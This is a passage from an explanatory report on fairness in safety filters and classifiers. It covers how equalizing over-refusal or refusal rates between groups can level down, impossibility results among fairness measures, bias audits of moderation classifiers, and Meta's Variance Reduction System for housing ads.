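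### How the weight on missed harm sets the level

The developer in the example ends up at 8% because of the weight on missed harmful requests. With a lower weight, a different common rate is cheapest:

| Cost of one missed harmful request | Parity at 2% | Parity at 5% | Parity at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongful refusals | **1,200** | 1,450 | 1,920 |
| 30 wrongful refusals | 2,800 | **2,350** | 2,560 |
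| 50 wrongful refusals | 4,400 | 3,250 | **3,200** |

The rate with the lowest total penalty changes from 2% to 5% when the weight on missed harmful requests reaches about 17, and from 5% to 8% at about 46. Refusing less often for B lets through more harmful requests, and a heavy weight makes the penalty for these large. Refusing more often for A catches a few more harmful requests, which offsets part of the penalty for the wrongful refusals. At high enough weights, closing the gap by making the filter stricter for A results in a lower total penalty than making it more lenient for B.

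This effect disappears if the developer gives missed harmful requests enough weight. If the developer considered one missed harmful request worse than 100 wrongful refusals, an 8% rate would be the best of the listed options for A even without a parity rule. Safety would then justify the extra refusals, and it would be wrong to attribute them to the parity rule. Leveling down occurs when missed harmful requests have enough weight to discourage the developer from helping B, but too little to justify the extra refusals for A.

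Developers of safety filters have good reason to weight missed requests heavily when a single one could do great harm, as with Anthropic's biology filter. Plain accuracy, which counts every error equally, would be a poor guide. In the example, parity at 2% is more accurate than the original filter, with 480 errors instead of 1,040, but a filter that refuses nothing is more accurate still, with only 400. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly warn that if fewer than 1% of people have a rare cancer, a program that never detects it is more than 99% accurate.

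### Equalizing both errors with coin flips

Equalizing over-refusal rates can create a gap between miss rates that were equal before. The original filter misses 10% of harmful requests from each group. When over-refusal is set at 8% for both groups, the filter misses 6% of harmful requests from group A and still misses 10% from group B, so it fails equalized odds.

To satisfy equalized odds at B's current rates, the filter must refuse 8% of A's harmless requests and catch exactly 180 of A's harmful ones. No threshold for A does both, because the filter distinguishes A's harmful requests from its harmless ones so well that a threshold refusing 8% of the harmless requests would catch 188 of the harmful ones.

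Hardt and colleagues solve this problem with randomness. If a system gives risk scores, a group can have two thresholds. The system refuses all requests above the upper one, passes all those below the lower one and refuses those in between with a fixed probability. If the system gives only yes-or-no decisions, their method changes some of them at random. In the example, the filter could refuse about 6.1% of the requests from A that it would have passed, and pass about 0.7% of those it would have refused. It would then refuse 800 of A's harmless requests and catch 180 of the harmful ones, the same as for B.

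The total cost is now 3,600. Group A has 600 more wrongful refusals, and this time the filter catches no more harmful requests than before. This is the clearest kind of leveling down. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes the method as naive randomization of some people in the advantaged group.

The loss follows from the definition of equalized odds. At any given over-refusal rate, a system can catch only a certain share of each group's harmful requests. If it must have the same rates of both errors for every group, it can't catch a larger share for any group than it can for the group where that share is lowest. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as an advantage, because an organization that wants a good system must then make it good for every group, which gives it a reason to collect better data about the groups it serves badly. In their view,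 the rule moves the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

That argument works best when worse decisions hurt the decision maker, as when a bank loses money by making worse lending decisions. When a filter refuses a harmless request at random, it hurts the user first, and the developer suffers only if enough users complain or leave. The incentive also takes time to work, and until the developer builds a better filter for B, users in A get refusals that help nobody.

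Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, examine the separate thresholds and the coin flips as moral choices in their own right. They argue that a fairness measure may suit a situation even though the method used to satisfy it has side effects that don't help the people the measure was meant to protect. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker rule, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the rate at which deserving people get the good outcome. For a filter, this means equal rates of over-refusal. The rule needs no coin flips, but as the example shows, it can still lead to 600 unnecessary refusals.

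### Choosing among finished models

A developer can level down without adjusting any thresholds, simply by choosing which model to release. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, score each candidate as follows:

score = accuracy − λ × gap between groups − cost of using the model

The weight λ represents how much accuracy the developer would give up for a smaller gap. When λ is zero, the score depends only on accuracy and cost, while at infinity accuracy has no effect. Kher and colleagues used the score to test ways of finding the best candidate quickly as new cases arrive. In one test, the candidates were 56 language models that labeled 2,000 online comments as toxic or not, and the gap was the difference in labeling rates by race.

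Two models with the same accuracy, cost and gap in error rates between groups get the same score, however badly each group fares. If only the gap counts, a model that labels every comment toxic scores at least as well as a good model, because its gap is zero.

Moderate weights can also mislead the developer in the filter example. Suppose the developer compares finished filters by total harm, measured in wrongful refusals, plus a penalty for the gap. The 8% filter's total harm is 200 higher than the original's, but it has no gap, so the developer would choose it once the penalty exceeds about 33 wrongful refusals per percentage point.

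Suppose another candidate keeps A at 2% and lowers B to 5%. It spares 300 people in B a wrongful refusal but misses ten more harmful requests than the original, so its total cost is 3,200, the same as the 8% filter's. However, it has a gap of three points, so any penalty on the gap would lead the developer to choose the 8% filter, which harms A and does nothing for B.

### What happened in experiments

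Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular free toolkits for fair machine learning, using the examples supplied with the toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees to predict whether people in a census dataset had high incomes. They ran the code three times, once each to equalize selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates. They allowed deeper trees than the original example did so that the models could tell the groups apart.

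All three runs narrowed the gap by improving results for the worse-served group and worsening them for the better-served one. Men were better served on selection and true positive rates, and women on true negative rates. A run with IBM's AI Fairness 360 that gave some training examples more weight than others had the same effect, raising women's figures and lowering men's. The paper is inconsistent about whether this run used credit or census data. Some of the other code samples in that toolkit didn't improve fairness even on their own training data.

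These runs show that common tools lower results for the better-served group, but not that the loss was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues left open at that point whether the drops were genuine leveling down. They then argued for rules that set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing fairness methods on image classifiers that recognize features such as eyeglasses. The test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups. Every method reduced accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, and all but one reduced recall, which many of them were supposed to equalize. The better-served group usually lost more, so the gap narrowed while both groups got worse results.

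Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to model size. A small model makes many errors even on its training data, and a fairness rule can shift those errors from one group to another. A large neural network makes almost no errors on its training data for either group, so a fairness rule applied to that data is already satisfied. The errors that matter appear only on new images. A method can still reduce the gap on new images by making the model worse overall, for instance by adding noise to training, because the groups' error rates converge as decisions become more random.

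The main test since then had a different outcome. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight methods to data in tables, such as credit and census records. They compared results in 256 combinations of method and task:

| Share of the group given the favorable outcome | Rose significantly | No significant change | Fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
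| Unprivileged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |

The method of Hardt and colleagues, one of the eight, on average reduced recall for the privileged group from 70.4% to 66.0% and raised it for the unprivileged group from 60.5% to 63.1%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods are "zero-sum" rather than leveling down, with one group's gains matched by the other's losses. But in a follow-up, they applied the best recent method only to the unprivileged groups. Those groups kept their gains, the privileged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. This suggests that the privileged groups' original losses were leveling down, even though they occurred alongside the other groups' gains, because those gains didn't depend on them.

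The follow-up increased the total share of favorable outcomes by about one percentage point. That matters where the total is fixed, as with places at a university. Goethals and colleagues prove that under a fixed limit, doing as much as possible for the worst-off group leads to equal harm for all groups. Leveling down would then mean leaving places empty. A language model's answers aren't usually rationed this way, although the human reviewers who check doubtful refusals may be.

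None of these experiments measured refusals, so they are indirect evidence about safety systems. The image results may be the better guide, because language models are also very large networks that can fit their training data closely. But a small filter that works from risk scores may behave more like the models for tabular data. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Maheshwari and others on image and language tasks, in which fairness methods harmed the best-served group without helping the worst-served one.

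### How a report of the gap hides the loss

Suppose the developer in the example publishes each filter's over-refusal gap and the share of all harmful requests it catches. The original filter has a gap of six points and catches 90%. The 8% filter has no gap and catches 92%, so it looks better in both respects. The 2% filter also has no gap but catches only 80%. It looks like the worst way of achieving equality, though it is the only one of the three that doesn't increase A's wrongful refusals.

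Adding an overall error rate helps only a little. Over-refusal across both groups rises from 5% to 8%, so readers can tell that at least one group is worse off, but not which one. Zietlow and colleagues found that researchers commonly reported overall accuracy alongside the gap between groups. When accuracy fell and the gap narrowed, readers took the drop as the usual tradeoff for helping the worse-served group, but that group had lost accuracy too.

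The gap can widen even when the worst-served group does better. Zietlow and colleagues developed a method that creates extra training images. In one test with 10,000 original images, it raised the lowest group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in recall widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The improvement was small, and in their wider comparison the method also reduced recall. Still, a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that made fewer errors for the worst-served group.

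Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate of the worst-served group instead. In the filter example, this would show that the 8% filter did not help B, whose over-refusal rate is 8% before and after. It would not show that A's rate rose from 2% to 8%. For that, the report must give each group's rate before and after the change.

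## Equal refusal rates when groups send different requests

A filter that never makes a mistake has error rates of zero for every group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal refusal rates, whenever one group's requests are harmful more often than another's. The developer can then reach parity only by making the filter less accurate.

### Parity for a perfect filter

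Suppose groups A and B each send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful in group A and 500 in group B. The base rates are 1% and 5%. A perfect filter refuses every harmful request and nothing else, so its refusal rates are also 1% and 5%. The developer can equalize them in several ways:

| Change to the filter | Refused (A, B) | Harmless requests refused from A | Harmful requests let through from B |
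|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse more from A | 500, 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Refuse fewer from B | 100, 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Do some of both | 300, 300 | 200 | 200 |

Any common rate from 1% to 5% produces 400 mistakes in total, and rates outside that range produce more. Raising A's refusal rate to 5% turns away about 4% of its harmless requests. This is leveling down, because users in A lose help and nobody in B gains anything. Lowering B's rate to 1% lets through 80% of its harmful requests, which hurts the people those requests target. Before the change, the system made no mistakes in either group, and A had a lower refusal rate only because it sent fewer harmful requests. Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out such a system, since one whose decisions match the facts "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

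Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general rule for any system that satisfies demographic parity:

error rate for A + error rate for B ≥ difference between the base rates

The error rate here is all mistakes divided by all requests. The rule holds because each mistake changes a group's number of refusals by only one. The correct numbers of refusals in the example differ by 400, so making them equal takes at least 400 mistakes. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference between the correct refusal rates, which is 2% in the example.

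The rule doesn't specify which group's requests will be handled wrongly, and group size can determine that. If A sent only 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the developer could reach parity by refusing 40 of A's harmless requests or by allowing 400 of B's harmful ones. A developer who wanted the fewest mistakes would refuse the 40 harmless requests, all of them from the smaller group.

Demographic parity also permits a filter that works for only one group. Suppose it refuses exactly the 500 harmful requests from B and 500 random requests from A. The refusal rates match, but the filter catches only about 5 of A's 100 harmful requests and refuses about 495 harmless ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that a similar pattern can arise by accident when developers have little training data about one group.

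Despite these problems, many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because nobody has to establish which decisions were correct, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) note in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before enforcing it, which requires some labels, but not many. If a developer labeled 1,000 random requests from each group in the example, about 10 from A and 50 from B would be harmful, enough to show that equal refusal rates would be a mistake.

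### Why the measures conflict

Now suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 of 100 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless requests refused | 198 of 9,900 | 190 of 9,500 |
| Refusal rate | 288 ÷ 10,000 = 2.9% | 640 ÷ 10,000 = 6.4% |
| Precision | 90 ÷ 288 = 31% | 450 ÷ 640 = 70% |

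The filter fails demographic parity by 3.5 percentage points. That gap is the difference in base rates (4 points) multiplied by the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests (90% − 2% = 88%). It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the filter refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, which would make it useless. Bargh and colleagues likewise conclude that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only with equal base rates or a random classifier.

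The filter also fails equal precision, by a much wider margin. It wrongly refuses about the same number of requests from each group, but it has five times as many harmful requests to catch in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship as an equation, which for a filter reads:

over-refusal rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share of harmful requests caught

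If a filter is equally precise for two groups and catches the same share of their harmful requests, different base rates force different over-refusal rates. Chouldechova used this relationship to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Because the program's high-risk label was about equally precise for both groups, its error rates had to differ between them.

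A developer who insisted on equal precision in the example would have to give something up:

- **Raise A's precision to 70%.** If the filter still catches 90 harmful requests from A, it can refuse only 38 harmless ones, so A's over-refusal rate must fall from 2% to 0.4%. That takes a much better filter for A.
- **Lower B's precision to 31%.** The filter can do this by refusing another 800 harmless requests from B, which raises B's over-refusal rate to about 10%. Nobody in A benefits, so this is leveling down.
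- **Keep over-refusal at 2% for both groups.** To bring B's precision down to A's, the filter would have to catch only about 86 of B's 500 harmful requests.

Chouldechova found a similar problem in the COMPAS data. Keeping precision equal while also equalizing false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that accepting unequal precision may be better, at least in some cases.

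*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that must meet three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 5% of the requests scored at 5% are harmful. The second is that harmful requests have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that harmless requests do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates of harmful requests.

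In the example, calibrated scores must average 1% in group A and 5% in group B, the same as the base rates. Suppose harmful requests score 90% on average in both groups. In A, the scores of all 10,000 requests must add up to 100, and the 100 harmful requests account for 90. The remaining 10 are spread over 9,900 harmless requests, an average of about 0.1%. In B, the harmful requests account for 450 out of 500, which leaves 50 for 9,500 harmless requests, an average of about 0.5%. Harmless requests from B must therefore score about five times as high on average as those from A, so the scores can't meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

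*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when groups have different base rates of harm, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of three conditions. The first is that scores have the same distribution in every group. The second is that scores have the same distribution in every group among harmful cases, and likewise among harmless cases. The third is that a given score implies the same chance of harm in every group.

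A developer who compares only refusals can appear to avoid the conflict. If the perfect filter refuses only 100 of B's harmful requests, both groups have a refusal rate of 1% and a precision of 100%, even though 80% of B's harmful requests get through. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition on scores also covers the requests that the filter passes, and about 4% of those from B are harmful, compared with none from A. Adding more measures would not guarantee fairness either. Smola and Smola proved that as long as the groups' data differ, a system can pass any finite list of such measures and still fail another.

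How much this conflict matters morally is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Green and Hu's objection that an incompatibility between statistics does not make fairness itself impossible. In the example, someone with a harmless request has a 2% chance of refusal in either group, despite the difference in precision. Precision matters more to people who act on refusals. A moderator who treated every refusal as a sign of bad intent would be wrong about 69% of the refused requests from A and 30% of those from B.

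### How the mix of test items can create a gap

Groups can also differ in the kinds of harmless text that a test contains about them. Imagine a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of plain harmless statements and 40% of harmless statements with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. It does this no matter which group a statement is about. If the test has 100 plain statements about one group, and 80 plain statements and 20 with reclaimed slurs about another, the false positive rates are 1% and 8.8%. The gap comes entirely from the test. (Balancing toxic and harmless prompts, as Al Hasan and Biswas did, would not remove it, because all of these statements are harmless.)

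Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, measured how much this matters in practice. They asked four Chinese language models to classify statements from HateCheck, a test of hate speech detection that covers seven target groups. HateCheck has 421 templates that are worded identically for every group. Its other templates apply only to particular groups, and most of them involve reclaimed slurs or words that merely look like slurs. For each shared template, they compared a model's errors for one group with its average error for the other six.

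On the full test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 percentage points. For statements worded identically across groups, the gap shrank to 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 statements about Black people that the model wrongly flagged were reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups.

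A developer who saw only the full test might equalize the rates by flagging more harmless statements about everyone else. The extra flags would do harm without helping people who use reclaimed slurs, and much of the gap they closed would be an artifact of the test. The errors on reclaimed slurs are still a problem because they can silence people talking about their own group. To fix them, the developer would have to teach the model to recognize reclaimed uses. The remaining gap may also be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

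Gaps in missed hate speech were much more persistent. With identical wording, Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations suggest a reason, as both treated a statement of disdain for "these women" as personal dislike but the same statement about trans people as hate speech. The same pattern appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 got wrong for women.

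To try to make the models treat groups consistently, Wang and Song then gave them HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, leaving them worse off.

A developer who looks only for differences between groups will miss errors that affect all groups equally. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, for example, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups.

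The test sentences are short and artificial, and all four models are Chinese, so the size of these gaps may differ in other systems. The method should still work for those systems, because any developer can change the group named in a sentence and keep the other words the same.

### An audit based on flag rates

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four commercial moderation classifiers without controlling wording in this way. They tested OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Cloud Natural Language, and a classifier from Clarifai. Most of the test data came from a set of online comments labeled with the groups they mention. A smaller set of Reddit comments covered political ideology.

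The audit used two measures. Demographic parity was the absolute difference between the share of comments about a majority group that were flagged and the same share for all other groups combined. For sexual orientation, for example, it compared comments about heterosexual people with comments about everyone else. Conditional statistical parity made the same comparison using only comments that a separate model had judged negative toward the group.

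OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps overall. Its demographic parity gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. All four classifiers had larger gaps for sexual orientation than for the other characteristics. Google's Cloud Natural Language came closest to parity, but it flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did.

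Neither measure accounts for whether a flag was correct. The gap for sexual orientation could mean that OpenAI's classifier made more mistakes about one group, or that the test had more toxic comments about that group. Looking only at negative comments helps a little, but a comment can be negative without being harmful. The comments came with toxicity labels, so Achara and Chhabra could have compared error rates. They reported absolute differences, so the figures also don't show which group had more comments flagged.

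The mix of comments in the test seems to have mattered here too. Among comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the gender gap fell from 7.4 to 3.5 points and the ethnicity gap rose from 5.1 to 10.4. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 brought Perspective closer to parity but moved Cloud Natural Language further from it.

Achara and Chhabra compared the classifiers with an "Always Fair" baseline, which labels each comment safe or unsafe at random with equal probability. On average, it flags half of the harmless comments and passes half of the harmful ones.

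### When the labels are biased

Defenders of demographic parity can reasonably object to the perfect-filter example because people decide which requests count as harmful. If those people judge one group more harshly, that group's measured base rate of harmful requests will be too high, and a filter that matches every label will repeat their mistakes.

There is evidence of such bias in labels for offensive language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. When annotators knew a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less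 likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 requests from each group are truly harmful, and that annotators have mislabeled 400 harmless requests from B because of their dialect. The labels still show base rates of 1% and 5%, and a filter that matches them still looks perfect. But it refuses 4% of B's harmless requests and none of A's, so the gap in refusal rates that seemed harmless before now points to a real injustice. Anyone who checked equalized odds against the labels would find no problem, a result that *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) calls a false impression of fairness.

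Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They studied training data in which earlier decision makers had wrongly labeled some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. For a filter, the equivalent is labeling harmless requests as harmful. They showed that a system trained on such labels to satisfy demographic parity still satisfies it on the true labels, because demographic parity depends only on the system's decisions. The same is true of equal over-refusal, but not of equalized odds.

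The result for equal over-refusal depends on an assumption that dialect bias probably violates. Liao and Naghizadeh assume that labeling errors affect qualified people at the same rate whatever their other features, so the cases still labeled as qualified are a representative sample of all qualified cases. In the example, the errors all fall on requests in one dialect, and the filter learns to refuse exactly those requests. It refuses none of the requests labeled harmless from either group, so the measured over-refusal rates are equal even though the actual rates differ.

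Even when the labels are biased, demographic parity doesn't determine how many requests the filter should refuse. If all 400 labels are wrong, the filter should refuse 100 requests from each group. But refusing 500 from each also satisfies parity, and it adds 400 wrongful refusals for A while leaving B's in place. If only 200 of the labels are wrong, the filter should refuse 100 requests from A and 300 from B, and parity would again force at least 200 mistakes.

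A better response is to correct the labels. Annotators who know the dialect could review a sample of requests from both groups, and the developer could retrain the filter on the results. If the filter then stopped refusing the mislabeled requests, B would be better off and A would lose nothing. A parity rule could even spread the damage from bad labels because, as Liao and Naghizadeh point out, it makes errors in B's labels affect decisions about A as well as B. They see this as an incentive to get better data, as Hardt and colleagues do with equalized odds.

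Correcting labels won't necessarily make a gap smaller. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova reanalyzed the COMPAS data, which record arrests rather than crimes. They assumed that white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police had caught fewer of them. Under most versions of this assumption, error rates differed more between the groups than in the original data.

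Fogliato and colleagues recommend calculating how much bias in the labels would overturn a finding. In the perfect-filter example, if A's labels are right, B's base rate is higher unless at least 400 of B's 500 harmful labels are wrong. If B had only 110 harmful labels to A's 100, ten wrong labels in B would erase the difference.

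## Deployed systems that reached equality by giving less

The experiments on fairness methods described so far used research datasets. The best evidence from a product in public use comes from advertising, not safety. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who saw a housing ad more closely match, by gender and race, the people who could have seen it.

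Meta built the system to settle a lawsuit. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the government alleged in June 2022 that the algorithms Meta used to select who saw housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, and agreed to change how it delivers these ads.

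An ad's audience can be lopsided even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes. The platform predicts who will find an ad relevant, and those predictions can follow stereotypes. Some groups cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. Groups also differ in how often they respond to ads. When response rates differ, equal delivery can make even a system with perfect predictions perform worse, much as demographic parity does to a perfect filter when base rates differ.

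### How the settlement measured equality

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen the ad in question. For each ad, Meta calculates:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the ad's views − group's share of the eligible audience's views|

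A view here is one display of an ad. The eligible audience's views include every ad its members saw in the past 30 days, so frequent users count for more. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women saw twice as many ads as the men, the target is two-thirds women. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

Suppose the target for an ad is half women and half men. Without any adjustment, women account for 600 of its views and men for 400. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta could bring it to zero in several ways:

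| Change | Views by women | Views by men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Move 100 views from women to men | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Add 200 views for men | 600 | 600 | 0% |
| Remove 200 views from women | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Remove views from both | 300 | 300 | 0% |

The formula uses only shares, so it gives the last four results the same score. Adding views for men is leveling up, and the last two changes are leveling down. Moving views is a transfer if the total can't grow.

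*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the system's aim as statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. The decision is whether to show someone an ad, and the rule doesn't take into account whether that person is looking for a home.

The settlement didn't require every ad to meet the target. In a January 2023 letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out what share of housing ads had to fall within each limit. The targets rose in three stages. For ads with more than 1,000 views, the share that had to have a gender variance of 10% or less was 82.6% by April 2023, 87.2% by August and 91.7% by December. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a review by the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, found that Meta met all the final targets. For ads with more than 1,000 views between September and December 2023,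 the figures were:

| Limit on variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Guidehouse recalculated these shares from Meta's counts of each group's views of each ad and got the same results as Meta. The counts didn't include costs, and Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it couldn't tell how many people would have seen an ad without the VRS.

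### Two other gaps in the targets

Imana, Shen and colleagues point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) that the settlement counts views, not people. If 100 men each see an ad for a home once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each account for half the views. With a target of half women and half men, the variance is zero, even though only one woman learned of the home.

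The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it gets 1,000 views or a million. Meta could therefore meet them while leaving its largest ads unadjusted. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used data on about 32,900 political ads, which had 1.3 billion views in total, and assumed that housing ads vary in size similarly. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all views, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. This calculation shows what the settlement permits, and there is no evidence that Meta chose ads this way.

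### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta choose the bids. Once a housing ad is running, the VRS repeatedly measures its variance and scales the bids up or down to reduce it. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival ad valued at 0.27. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.29 and the ad wins. If it multiplies the bid by 0.8, the total value falls to 0.21.

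A machine learning model chooses the direction of the adjustment by predicting which adjustment will reduce the ad's variance. It uses a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of that variance, but not the person's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that if this works, the effect is the same as using gender and race directly.

The system can raise bids for the group that sees too little of an ad, lower them for the group that sees too much, or do both. Raising bids makes each view more expensive, so a fixed budget buys fewer views. With lower bids, the ad loses auctions it would have won, often for the people who were cheapest to reach. Either adjustment can shrink the ad's total audience while making the groups' shares of it more equal.

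### What happened to the ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, once with the VRS and once without. They turned the VRS on by labeling the ad as a housing ad. Because Meta can reject real housing ads that lack this label, the six ads were instead for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

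Each copy of an ad went to a different list of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Separate lists kept the two copies from bidding against each other, but the copies may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated every comparison on three sets of lists. With six ads, three repetitions and separate tests for gender and race, they had 36 pairs of copies to compare.

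In all 18 race tests, the VRS reduced variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. There was less variance by gender to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS.

These figures depend on an estimate of Meta's target, which outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS, so those ads would probably look close to the target even if the estimate were wrong. But their audiences were also much more alike than those of the unadjusted ads, and the estimate can't account for that.

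On average, the VRS also reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. The higher cost largely follows from the smaller reach, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 10% fewer people, each person costs about 11% more.

A smaller total audience doesn't prove leveling down, because one group may have lost viewers so that the other could gain some. Checking this requires the results for each group, which Imana and colleagues reported for the hair product ad. Without the VRS, Meta showed this ad mostly to Black people and women. In four of the six pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other had no matching gain.

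Nobody gained in those four pairs, so they are clear cases of leveling down. But four pairs is a small sample, and the ad was cheap and promoted a product the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover. Results for real housing ads, which have larger budgets and longer runs, could be better or worse.

### An alternative that reached more people

Imana and colleagues tested whether equal audiences simply cost more, as a defender of the VRS could argue. They split the $20 into four budgets of $5 and ran separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They then compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS.

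In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person, so at least part of the loss under the VRS was avoidable. However, Imana and colleagues didn't compare the split budget with an unadjusted ad, so the result doesn't show that equality was achieved without any loss.

Other evidence suggests that it often isn't. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency whose Google ads offered help to people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach women and men equally, but Google showed the ads more often to users it had labeled male. Splitting the budget by gender can correct this, but finer targeting tends to raise costs. A gender split also leaves out users whose gender Google can't infer, whom advertisers can't target directly. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split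 that included these users and found that it reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting by gender alone.

People with no gender label are easy to overlook in Meta's system too, because the variance formula leaves out their ad views. If an adjustment reduced the number of them who saw an ad, the measured gap between women and men wouldn't change.

Meta would have to split housing advertisers' budgets by race or gender itself, because platforms in the US bar advertisers from demographic targeting for housing, jobs and credit. Imana and colleagues argue that this is practical because Meta already estimates race for the VRS and offers tools that divide a budget between campaigns.

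### Whether the settlement still applies

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026, four years after the court approved it. The court can enforce it only until it expires, and nothing in its terms requires Meta to run the VRS afterward. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta is now free to change the system or turn it off. Corpus and Koenecke wrote shortly before the expiry date that the VRS was still operating.

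The last public check of the system seems to be Guidehouse's, which confirmed that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no later review.

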